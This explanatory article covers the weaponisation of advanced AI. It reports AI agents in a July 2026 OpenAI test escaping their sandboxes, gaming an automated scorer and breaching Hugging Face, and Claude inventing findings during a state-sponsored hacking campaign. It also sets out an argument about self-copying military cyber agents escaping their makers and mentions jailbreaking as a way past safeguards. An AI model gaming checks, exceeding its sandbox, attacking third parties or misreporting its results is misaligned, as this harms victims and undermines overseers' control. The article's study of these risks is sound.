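# The deliberate use of advanced AI and enhanced minds as weapons

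## What it means to use an advanced mind as a weapon

The weaponisation of advanced minds is the deliberate use of very capable AI systems, or of people with technically enhanced abilities, to harm, coerce or dominate others. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But much of the concern is about machines far more capable than any human and humans far more capable than today's, neither of which exists yet. The subject spans computer security, arms control, military law and moral philosophy.

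A superintelligence is an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* distinguishes superintelligence, which it calls hypothetical, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would work at roughly the human level across a wide range of tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for either.

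An enhanced mind is a human mind with abilities raised beyond the normal range by drugs, devices, genetic selection or other technical means. A pill that let a pilot reason clearly after two nights without sleep would be a modest enhancement. Brain emulation, the most speculative related idea, is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Unlike an AI system, which can run in as many copies as its operator has computers for, an enhanced mind belongs to a single person, who has rights and can refuse an order.

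To weaponise a technology is to use or adapt it deliberately to harm, coerce or dominate people, a broader meaning than "weapon" has in the law of war. Very little in AI is inherently harmful. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI "dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is", meaning that it can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. A drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives, and a program that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who use them to break in. Brundage and colleagues doubted that researchers could simply avoid such work, since many of the tasks most worth automating are themselves dual-use.

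Uplift is how much AI help increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose 10 in 100 novices can finish a laboratory procedure with a web search, and 25 in 100 can finish it with a web search and an AI system. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Because uplift is measured against what people could do without AI, an AI answer that looks alarming can give almost no uplift if a library would have served as well.

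### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A deliberate attack and an accident can look identical to the victim. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally. A malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Loss of control is a more specific term for AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin similarly distinguishes "misuse risks", which come from human decisions, from "accident risks", such as a takeover by an AI system with its own goals. However, Martin's misuse category is wider than weaponisation because it includes slow breakdowns of infrastructure and public trust that nobody wanted.

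An attack that no person ordered helps show what counts as using an advanced mind as a weapon. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could break into computers. OpenAI ran them as agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) and kept them in sandboxes (closed environments cut off from the internet). It had also disabled some safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent or detect harmful use) to measure the models' full ability.

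The sandboxes failed to isolate the agents. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, developed a way to cheat on the test within four hours, and then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept it (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. They found login credentials publicly exposed online and eventually ran their own code on several of the company's servers.

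OpenAI described these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The break-in therefore had a victim but no human attacker. If an employee had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, the same commands would have been misuse.

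For some days, the agents were clearly doing things their operator neither wanted nor knew about. The attack was still not loss of control on the strict definition used by Bengio and colleagues, since OpenAI detected the behaviour and responded to it. Using evidence from before December 2025, they had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, and that judgement now looks less secure. The public record has gaps. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to one week of an episode that lasted about two months.

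The attack was not an isolated case. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such accidents also matter for the study of misuse because they demonstrate an ability that someone could use deliberately. One security lesson OpenAI drew was that hostile actors may also start using collectives of attacking agents.

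### Three roles for an advanced mind

An advanced mind can do the harm itself. In a familiar small-scale fraud, software imitates a grandson's voice on the telephone and asks his grandmother for money. Cyberattacks by AI agents and weapons that pick their own targets are larger examples. Brundage and colleagues explained why automation changes such attacks even when the method is old. A fraudster could send a million crude emails, nearly all of which would fail, or research one victim and write one convincing message, because convincing messages took skilled labour. Software that does the research and the writing removes much of that labour, so an attacker can send convincing messages to many people.

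An advanced mind can also help someone build a different weapon. A first-time baker with only a recipe may not know why a loaf failed. If an experienced baker looks at a photograph and explains that the dough was too cold, the next loaf may well succeed. An AI system can give this kind of help without handling anything dangerous, and the harm comes later, from the weapon the person builds. The worry extends to weapons nobody has thought of yet. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. Faster science could shorten that interval for future weapons and leave governments less time to respond.

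An advanced mind can also replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Rulers depend on police officers, soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom may refuse an order, resign or tell someone about it. Brundage and colleagues noted that one facial recognition system, once trained, can watch many cameras for much less than the cost of hiring analysts, and that military drone operators frequently develop post-traumatic stress even though they kill from a distance. Because people find it hard to harm others, leaders have been limited in what they can order, and automation weakens that limit.

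Enhanced people suit some of these roles better than others. A soldier with sharper senses could do direct harm more effectively, and a chemist with a better memory could build a weapon sooner. But neither would be much use to a ruler who wants to stop relying on human helpers, because enhanced people can still refuse orders.

### Who might do it, and what they lack

States already have scientists, laboratories, money and armies, and several have run programmes for weapons of mass destruction without any help from AI. 80,000 Hours considers states and large companies the most likely holders of the strongest AI systems. But states lack speed, enough loyal and competent people, and the ability to do things no human staff could do, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a large swarm. A state may also lack a secure lead over its rivals, and some strategists think superintelligence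 could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

Non-state groups are short of nearly everything except intent. Expertise is the gap that AI could most plausibly fill. Cheap hardware has done something similar before: hobby drones let the Islamic State launch attacks from the air, which only armies could previously do. For access to a strong AI system, a group could

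- word its requests so as to slip past the safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking;
- steal the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let whoever holds them run the model and alter it;
- download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy and whose developer can no longer withdraw it or watch how people use it.

80,000 Hours still thinks it less likely that terrorists or rogue states would get hold of AI capable of creating new weapons of mass destruction. The likelihood depends on how long only a few actors control the best models.

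Insiders have the opposite problem. An engineer at an AI developer may be able to reach an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, as OpenAI's were in part during the July tests, and an official may command police or troops. Both have access that a terrorist group would want. But an insider can do only so much alone, and recruiting accomplices could expose the plot. Thousands of obedient AI agents would do the work that otherwise requires accomplices.

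### The kinds of harm

The possible harms run from the ordinary to the final, and one can lead to another.

- Deaths. An engineered pandemic is the case that most worries 80,000 Hours, because a pathogen can spread undetected and a designed one could be more infectious and more lethal than anything in nature.
- Destroyed infrastructure: power, payments, hospitals. In one of the invented scenarios that Martin uses, a computer virus aimed at one country's banks spreads and cuts tens of millions of people off from their money.
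- Stolen secrets, which can be an end in themselves or a way to get at someone else's weapons.
- Lost political freedom, through surveillance, propaganda and the replacement of people who might have refused.
- War between states. A government need not use a new weapon to cause one, since a rival's belief that it has the weapon can upset deterrence.
- Extinction, or the permanent loss of any worthwhile future.

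Opinions differ on how likely the worst outcomes are and how they would come about. 80,000 Hours considers cyberattacks unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on their own, but a break-in could do so indirectly, for instance by triggering the release of nuclear weapons or giving a group the information for a biological one. Martin rates AI-driven war as highly severe and moderately plausible, and an unshakeable worldwide dictatorship as nearly as severe but implausible. Martin presents these ratings as first impressions. They draw on a 2019 survey of researchers whose median confidence in their own estimates was only 2 out of 7.

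In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported by 80,000 Hours, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI will let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share expressed that level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question did not separate the likelihood of an outcome from its severity, so the figures cannot serve as forecasts.

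### What exists at the end of 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the strongest AI systems are superhuman only at some tasks. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, reported gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and an agent that found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. They also reported failures at simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. In the July attack, agents got out of a sandbox and into another company's servers. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told NDTV that OpenAI's internal models had solved, in a few hours, several mathematical problems that had stood for decades. He called AI abilities "spiky", with common sense among the weak points, and thought superintelligence could be a year to eighteen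 months away. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think it may arrive as soon as 2027. These are forecasts, and there is no agreed test for whether superintelligence has arrived.

The evidence on deliberate use varies greatly in kind and strength. Some of it comes from events. An AI system has carried out most of an espionage campaign, diplomats in Geneva have negotiated over autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), and an American court has taken up a dispute about them. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological arms have decades of history, while controls on chips, models and users are partly in force and partly proposals. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices towards biological weapons comes from experiments that compare people who have AI help with people who do not.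 Lawyers argue over how existing rules apply to enhanced soldiers, though armies have only some of the techniques under discussion. Three other claims are arguments about the future, and for now they can be no stronger than their premises. They are that AI could let a small group seize a country, that superintelligence could decide the contest between states, and that enhanced intelligence would put mass destruction within the reach of a few.

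## An espionage campaign run largely by an AI system

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

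The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software as an agent. In intrusions Anthropic had found a few months earlier, people used AI but still directed the work. This time Claude did most of the hands-on work while people supervised. Anthropic believes this campaign was the first documented cyberattack that an AI system carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

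### What Claude did and what people decided

The group built software that gave tasks to several instances of Claude, collected the results and carried them from one stage to the next. An operation could continue for days without anyone having to explain it to Claude again.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Picked the organisations |
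| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding weaknesses | Found flaws and tested whether they would let an attacker in | Approved the move from looking to breaking in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login credentials and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of credentials and access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
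| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes.

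Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak there were thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could have typed instructions. The operators' small share of the work, however, included the most important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal. The estimate also seems to cover only running the campaign, not building the software behind it.

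The 80 to 90% figure does not measure uplift, which would require a comparison with the same hackers working without AI. A state-sponsored group could presumably have broken into some of these organisations anyway. It relied mostly on ordinary security software that anyone can obtain, and its own programming went into connecting that software to Claude. The most likely gain was in labour, because a few people could work on many targets at once.

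Claude also made mistakes that limited its usefulness. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting login credentials that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors are a particular problem in espionage because a government that acts on invented intelligence may be worse off than if it had none.

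### How much of the account outsiders can check

Outside critics objected that Anthropic's report contained too little evidence, and the text supports much of that complaint. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain why it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. It published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders look for the same hackers. Its estimate of Claude's share of the work depends on logs that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic did share information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, which answers part of the criticism, but the public still has to rely on the company's account.

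Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It argued in the same report that defenders need Claude because attackers can use it, so describing Claude as dangerous also promoted it as valuable. But the company also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that Claude had invented results, neither of which helps sell the product. The broad outline is credible, but the attribution and the percentage are less so.

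### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

Over the following year, much more evidence appeared, a large part of it from Google's threat intelligence group. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application" of generative AI by attackers. Google's analysts had also found, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw for which no fix exists yet) that they believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* said only that the discovery "may have prevented" this.

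*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported in September that Google had found criminals and states increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. Anthropic published a new threat report the same month. Its cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026).

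Until November, Google had described only partly automated sequences of scanning and attack. That month it described a more autonomous system, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. Google's analysts had found the system on an exposed server. It studied newly published software patches, worked out which flaws they fixed, and wrote and launched exploits without human involvement. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* noted that Google did not report attacks that were autonomous at every stage.

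ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through a break-in, was the most widely discussed tool of the autumn. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its own network to find weaknesses. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the network. The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against many targets. The developer withdrew the program in October, but copies still circulate.

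State hackers also adopted ARTEX. Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, reported on 6 November that the security company CrowdStrike had found a China-linked group using it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries within 11 days. GTG-1002 had targeted about 30. But the number of targets is a poor guide to the damage. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reported that CrowdStrike had counted "at least nine" organisations actually compromised.

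### Confirmed incidents and claimed ones

The European Commission is the clearest case of a victim confirming an AI-assisted attack. It detected the intrusion on 22 October 2026 and took several applications offline as a precaution. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who called the episode "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool. He would not name the attackers or the tool, and said investigators had so far found no evidence of a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. The Commission has confirmed that the attackers used AI, but has not confirmed how much of the work AI did.

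South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica. The FBI separately linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people.

Even official figures need careful reading. The FBI first stated that an attack on customers of a backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. A later version, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), changed this to "attempted sign-ins". The security company Huntress identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers had actually compromised, about 7% of the original figure.

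The evidence for the thefts from Mexican government networks is weaker. Esen (2026), in *Whom will the militarization of AI serve?*, wrote that attackers used Claude and, when it reached its limits, ChatGPT to steal about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data between December 2025 and January 2026. The victims reportedly included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several local governments. If the figure is right, the attackers took far more than anything Anthropic described in GTG-1002. But Esen's article is a newspaper opinion column and gives no source for the Mexican figures. It also puts GTG-1002's activity at thousands of requests per second, far above the rate in Anthropic's report.

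Many of the remaining claims come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), for instance, presents the company's November findings together with its own defensive product. But these companies also see more attacks than anyone else, so ignoring them would leave very little evidence. Their descriptions of particular tools and intrusions deserve more trust than their estimates of the overall threat.

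The security company ESET studied state-aligned hacking groups from April to September 2026 and found that they used AI mainly to speed up laborious tasks, such as developing malware and building fake websites. Jean-Ian Boutin, its director of threat research, gave this assessment in БНТ Новини's *Изкуственият интелект отваря нови възможности за кибератаки, предупреждават експерти* (2026). ESET's and Google's findings differ, but both may be right, since one autonomous system on one server is little evidence of what most groups do every day.

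Other incidents show how readily people now suspect AI. In early November hackers tampered with refrigeration at dozens of European grocery stores in one night, and the attacks also affected French blood banks. Some observers suspected Russia and others Iran. Sabin found no clear evidence that AI played a part. North Korean hackers probably used automation to move the stolen money and cover their tracks after a record theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In mid-November, outages in the United States hit banks, Microsoft services and air traffic. When Stanton reviewed the evidence in *What is ARTEX?* (2026), officials had not linked any of these outages to cyberattacks or AI.

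### What a simulated network can measure

Reports of real attacks are a biased sample because attackers do not publish their failures. Controlled tests avoid this problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are artificial networks built for practice attacks. A complete attack on one of these ranges takes 32 steps.

Long sequences are much harder than their individual steps. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time, with no second attempts, would complete all 32 steps in only about 19% of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 72%. Small gains in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually finishes. Real agents can retry after a mistake, but they can also build on a false belief for many steps, as Claude did when it reported credentials that did not work.

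The range has no live defenders to investigate alerts, disconnect machines or change passwords during an attack. A model that sets off many alerts can therefore do as well there as one that stays hidden, although in a well-guarded bank it might be stopped within an hour. The range is also known to contain a route to the goal, which a real network may not. A complete run would show that a model can link many stages of an attack, but not how often it could defeat an organisation that was watching.

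### Military cyber agents and critical infrastructure

Espionage does limited damage compared with an attack on power or water supplies. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such attacks could become catastrophic even without superintelligence if armed forces build fully autonomous agents to plan and carry out cyber operations.

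They begin with feasibility, arguing that AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use the access to achieve a goal. Most of the remaining work, they say, would be joining the parts together. The GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed a few months later, partly supports this premise. Its software joined the stages, but people still made the main decisions.

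States also have a motive to use AI agents as weapons. Many already coerce rivals by threatening their infrastructure, and an agent could be programmed to strike back even if an enemy had destroyed the government that launched it. Dubber and Lazar compare such agents to the automatic nuclear retaliation systems of the Cold War, and expect them to appeal to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They fear that competition will push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

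The last step in the argument is that a program could last longer than an armed robot after escaping its operators. The robot soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a program could copy itself across computers in many countries, and defenders would have to find every copy to be sure it was gone. The catastrophe would then begin with the deliberate use of a weapon and become an accident when its makers lost control of it.

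One of three objections Dubber and Lazar answer is that autonomous agents are too fragile and would fail in unfamiliar conditions or fall for an enemy's tricks. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than battlefields, because network traffic follows fixed rules and comes with labels. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs of 2017, caused more than $14 billion in damage even though they could not adapt. This answers the objection only in part, because Claude's errors in the GTG-1002 campaign were about what it had achieved rather than what network traffic meant, and fixed network rules do not prevent such errors.

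Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them spreading. Dubber and Lazar point to past breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without being detected in time. They also think a well-designed agent would spread selectively. It is therefore plausible that some copies would survive in neglected parts of the internet, though it is less clear that they could do much. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that a model scattered over distant machines would run slowly and be hard to coordinate, but they regard this as an engineering problem that a well-resourced state could solve within a few years.

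Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could simply ban these weapons, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and showing a secret exploit to inspectors destroys the exploit's value. Software also leaks. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon had them. Dubber and Lazar would rather keep the agents from spreading, develop AI defences, and make sure people can run water and power systems by hand.

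The argument is weakest in moving from access to lasting physical damage. Someone who gets into a water company's office network does not yet control its pumps. Equipment differs from site to site, and an attacker who wants to break it rather than briefly stop it has to understand the physical process. Staff may also be able to switch to manual control, although Dubber and Lazar note that many operators lack this fallback. They define catastrophe as starting at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. To reach that level, an attack would have to cause severe damage in many places and keep people from repairing it.

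Practitioners who spoke to Sabin were more worried about ordinary neglect. Mike Searight, a former public-sector technology chief, compared the refrigeration attacks to earlier ones on American water systems and said, "Nobody looked until it made the news." CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers tested ARTEX and found it much faster than a human, but said that such tools still need weaknesses to exploit. Their accounts support Dubber and Lazar's advice on resilience more than their forecast. Attackers can already break into infrastructure without advanced AI, and faster tools could let them reach more of it at once, but nobody has demonstrated a self-sustaining agent that could cause a worldwide disaster.

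### Whether attack or defence gains more

An AI system that understands a flaw well enough to exploit it can also help to repair it. Google has built agents that find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002.

Much depends on how fast people install security patches. Suppose a hospital takes ten days to install one, and attackers need eight days to work out the flaw and exploit it. The hospital is exposed for two days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a few hours, it is exposed for nearly all ten. Finding flaws faster does not solve this and can make it worse, because attackers can study every published patch.

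Google's figures suggest that this race matters more than the hunt for unknown flaws, or zero-days. Disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to NTN24, while zero-days rose only from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, before a jump to 22 in August. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a larger scale. Known issues usually have a fix, but the August jump in zero-days is a reason not to count on attackers continuing to rely on them.

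Hurried repairs carry their own risks. The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* reported that technology experts blamed rushed patching for some of November's American outages, including the hours-long halt to flights. The article did not name the experts, so this remains a suspicion. But it illustrates an asymmetry, since an attacker can fail against 190 organisations and still benefit from ten, whereas a defender's single faulty repair may shut down the system it was meant to protect.

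False results also burden defenders. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, published two fixes in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. NTN24 reported that AI had probably written many of them and that security teams had to check them while looking for real attacks. Attackers can sometimes make victims pay for the computing used in attacks. Criminals who broke into companies' cloud accounts ran up more than $100,000 in AI charges in a single day.

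Defenders have a clear advantage for now because the new tools leave recognisable traces. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), citing Google's findings, reports that they "trade stealth for velocity", though Google expects them to become stealthier. Alerts are useful only if a response follows in time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* noted that ARTEX's speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate. Organisations with automated responses are therefore better placed.

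A developer can release a cyber-capable model to trusted defenders first, and can ban hackers who use its service, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But it can't control who uses an open-weight model once people run it on their own computers, so the defenders' head start lasts only until such models catch up. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that capable Chinese open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight".

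The balance will probably differ between organisations. A large software company can have AI search its code every night and install the repairs by morning. A small water utility may rely on equipment that nobody has updated in ten years and whose supplier no longer exists. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that organisations with weak defences and outdated technology are especially vulnerable to AI-accelerated hacking, Sabin reported. Better tools for finding flaws are of little use to these organisations if they lack the money and staff to replace faulty equipment.

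## AI help for groups seeking biological or chemical weapons

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes months of laboratory work, and one misunderstanding can ruin all of it, whereas hackers who fail at one network can try another within minutes. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that hoped to kill huge numbers of people, is the best-known group to have attempted both kinds of weapon. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, put the toll at thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured.

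That was far below what the cult wanted. Its biological programme did worse and caused no known deaths, though Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, described it as the most extensive biological weapons programme yet uncovered outside a government.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money, buildings, trained scientists and several years, but on one reading it lacked specialist understanding. Its members unknowingly grew a harmless strain of a biological agent, and the chemical they released in Tokyo was impure. A specialist might have noticed either problem quickly. But a specialist approached by a terrorist group may go to the police, whereas an AI system without safeguards could answer the same questions at any hour.

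The opposing view is that much of the necessary skill cannot be written down. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the main study of the cult Aum Shinrikyo (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quoted him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", but he thought a properly trained person could do chemistry by following a recipe. If he is right, written advice from an AI system would help more with chemical weapons than with biological ones. But chemical weapons don't spread from one victim to the next, so a group would need a great deal of material to kill very large numbers of people.

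A group also needs equipment, secrecy and people who will admit mistakes, and an AI system can't supply any of these. Followers of a revered leader may be afraid to admit mistakes.

Both sides can cite Aum, whose trained scientists still failed. That suggests general knowledge was not enough, but better advice could have corrected some of their errors. Bleek also concluded that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group that persistent would have many chances to use an AI adviser, even one that was often wrong.

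There is very little other history to learn from. Bleek counted only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons of this type, Aum Shinrikyo's and the contaminated letters posted in the United States in 2001. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted that the group's failed biological programme had attracted far less study than its chemical attacks.

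### Expected harm as a product

Expected harm is the average toll over many imagined repetitions of the same period. For groups seeking these weapons, it is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = willing groups × chance that each tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose that over ten years 200 groups want to carry out such an attack, 5% of them try, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack kills an average of 10,000 people. That gives ten attempts, 0.2 expected successes and 2,000 expected deaths. These numbers and those in the table are invented. Each row of the table keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

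| Change | Willing groups | Chance of trying | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 5% | 2% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely | 200 | 5% | 2.8% | 10,000 | 2,800 |
| More groups think it worth trying | 200 | 10% | 2.8% | 10,000 | 5,600 |
| Suppliers refuse suspicious orders | 200 | 10% | 1.4% | 10,000 | 2,800 |
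| Better vaccines and hospitals | 200 | 10% | 1.4% | 5,000 | 1,400 |

Uplift directly changes the chance of success. Here it adds 800 expected deaths, but it would add only eight if there were two willing groups instead of 200. Knowing the uplift therefore reveals little about the danger without estimates of the other three factors. AI could also change those factors, by making an attempt look less hopeless or by helping to design a deadlier weapon. Some philosophers expect enhanced intelligence to increase the number of people capable of an attack.

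The average also doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are. If nine in ten successful attacks killed 100 people and the tenth killed 100,000, the average would be about 10,000 deaths per attack, nearly all from the tenth. Most decades would pass with no deaths, and nobody could tell from that whether the risk was low.

As in the 32-step network attack, the chances at each step multiply. With five independent steps and a 40% chance at each, an attempt succeeds about 1% of the time. Raising each chance by a factor of 1.4, to 56%, increases the success rate about fivefold, to 5.5%. But if the group can't obtain one essential material, its chance of success is zero however good the advice. The disagreement over Aum is largely about which steps limited the group's success.

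AI would mainly save time for a state programme that is already likely to succeed. If its chance of success is 80%, AI can raise that chance by a factor of at most 1.25. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cited a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, which the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions ban.

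Forecasters have a poor record of predicting how many groups will attempt attacks with these weapons. After the Tokyo attack, several senior American officials and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No such attack occurred in that time.

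Even a company that can read users' conversations may not be able to tell what they intend. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had blocked people whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that they were working scientists and that the company said it could not assert that they had meant any harm. None of them had used the company's strongest models, according to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The cases add little to an estimate of how many people would use the models to kill, though they are evidence of what the models can do.

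### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do complex biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the web, and 76 with the web alone.

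The trial ran from June to August 2025 in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of the tasks modelled the core steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers gave participants goals and an inventory of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

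Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

AI users did somewhat better on individual tasks and steps. Their success rate was higher on four of the five tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive and growing, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other participants. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

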